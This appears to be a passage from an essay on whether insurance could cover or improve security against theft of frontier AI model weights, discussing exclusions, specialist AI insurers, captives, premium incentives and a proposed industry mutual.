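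Most of these changes have little to do with stolen weights, which general liability insurance was already unlikely to cover. But W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and Leung and colleagues list a version for policies that protect company directors. If shareholders sued an AI developer's directors for failing to guard its weights, an insurer whose policy included this wording could try to refuse the claim. Cyber insurers have also started to cap some AI losses. According to Assured (2026), which discusses a *Financial Times* report, the losses that QBE and Beazley were capping included those from unauthorised use of AI systems.

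Developers have struggled to buy enough cover even for harm to others. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged it, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. He was most worried that one mistake by a provider could cause losses at 1,000 or 10,000 of its customers at once.

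New insurers have begun to specialise in AI, mostly covering companies that use it or build products on it. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million.

| Cover | Highest reported limit | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Crown Jewel Protector, 2023 | $25m | A stolen trade secret |
| Armilla | $25m | Errors and rule-breaking by an AI system |
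| AIUC | $50m | Harm caused by AI agents |
| OpenAI's reported cover, 2025 | up to $300m | Emerging AI risks |
| Most that any company can buy (Trout) | about $20bn | Property and liability risks |

AIUC ties its insurance to an audit against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. A software company can use the audit both to get insured and to reassure customers. But the standard addresses a different problem from keeping a frontier model's weights secret. RAND's security levels are a closer match for that problem.

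Nolan quotes Anthropic's prospectus as warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is about harm to other people from models that someone misuses or that act on their own. A thief could cause such harm with stolen weights, but the victims' losses would be separate from the profit Anthropic lost because its model was copied.

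OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can hold money in reserve and buy further cover from reinsurers. A developer could use one so that it could afford its next training run after a theft. But the parent's shareholders still bear whatever loss the captive doesn't pass on, so a captive does little to reduce expected theft.

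No insurer seems to have announced a policy that pays a frontier developer for profit lost to stolen weights, so there is no premium to compare with investors' judgement of the risk. The lack of such a policy is poor evidence that theft is likely, because losses would be hard to value and prove, which would discourage insurers even if theft were rare.

### Could premiums raise security?

If insurers did cover weights, they could charge careful developers less or refuse careless ones. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that insurers have often made new technologies safer this way. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit if he is right. His best recent evidence is that cyber insurers now agree on requiring a second login check and software that watches each computer for intruders. Some also scan their customers' systems continuously instead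 of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study CSIS discusses, were much more critical. They found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers may also have helped finance criminals by paying ransoms. Insurers can make money without improving anyone's security. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims.

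The two accounts are partly compatible, since the improvements Trout describes are recent. But a second login check belongs to the lowest of RAND's five levels, which frontier developers passed long ago. To judge whether a developer could resist a foreign intelligence agency, an insurer would need experts that few insurers employ.

An insurer that can't judge security has to base premiums on things it can see, such as a company's size. Trout thinks even crude premiums are useful because they discourage too much risky activity. For theft, though, a premium that rose with the model's value and ignored how well the developer guarded it would act like a tax on training.

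Current limits are also too low for premiums to influence a frontier developer. Suppose better security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%, and the insurer charges twice its expected claims. On $2 billion of cover, the premium falls from $200 million to $80 million, and the $120 million saved would pay for a lot of security. On $25 million of cover, the premium falls from $2.5 million to $1 million, a saving of $1.5 million, which is less than the cost of a few good engineers.

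Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies would own together, modelled partly on the nuclear industry's. He proposes it for catastrophic accidents, but it would also have one advantage for theft. A stolen model can take customers from every developer, so an insurer that covered them all would have a reason to pay for protection that no single company would buy. However, members would have to let the mutual inspect their defences. Trout suggests that their own engineers could work there on loan, which would reveal each company's weak points to employees of its closest competitors.
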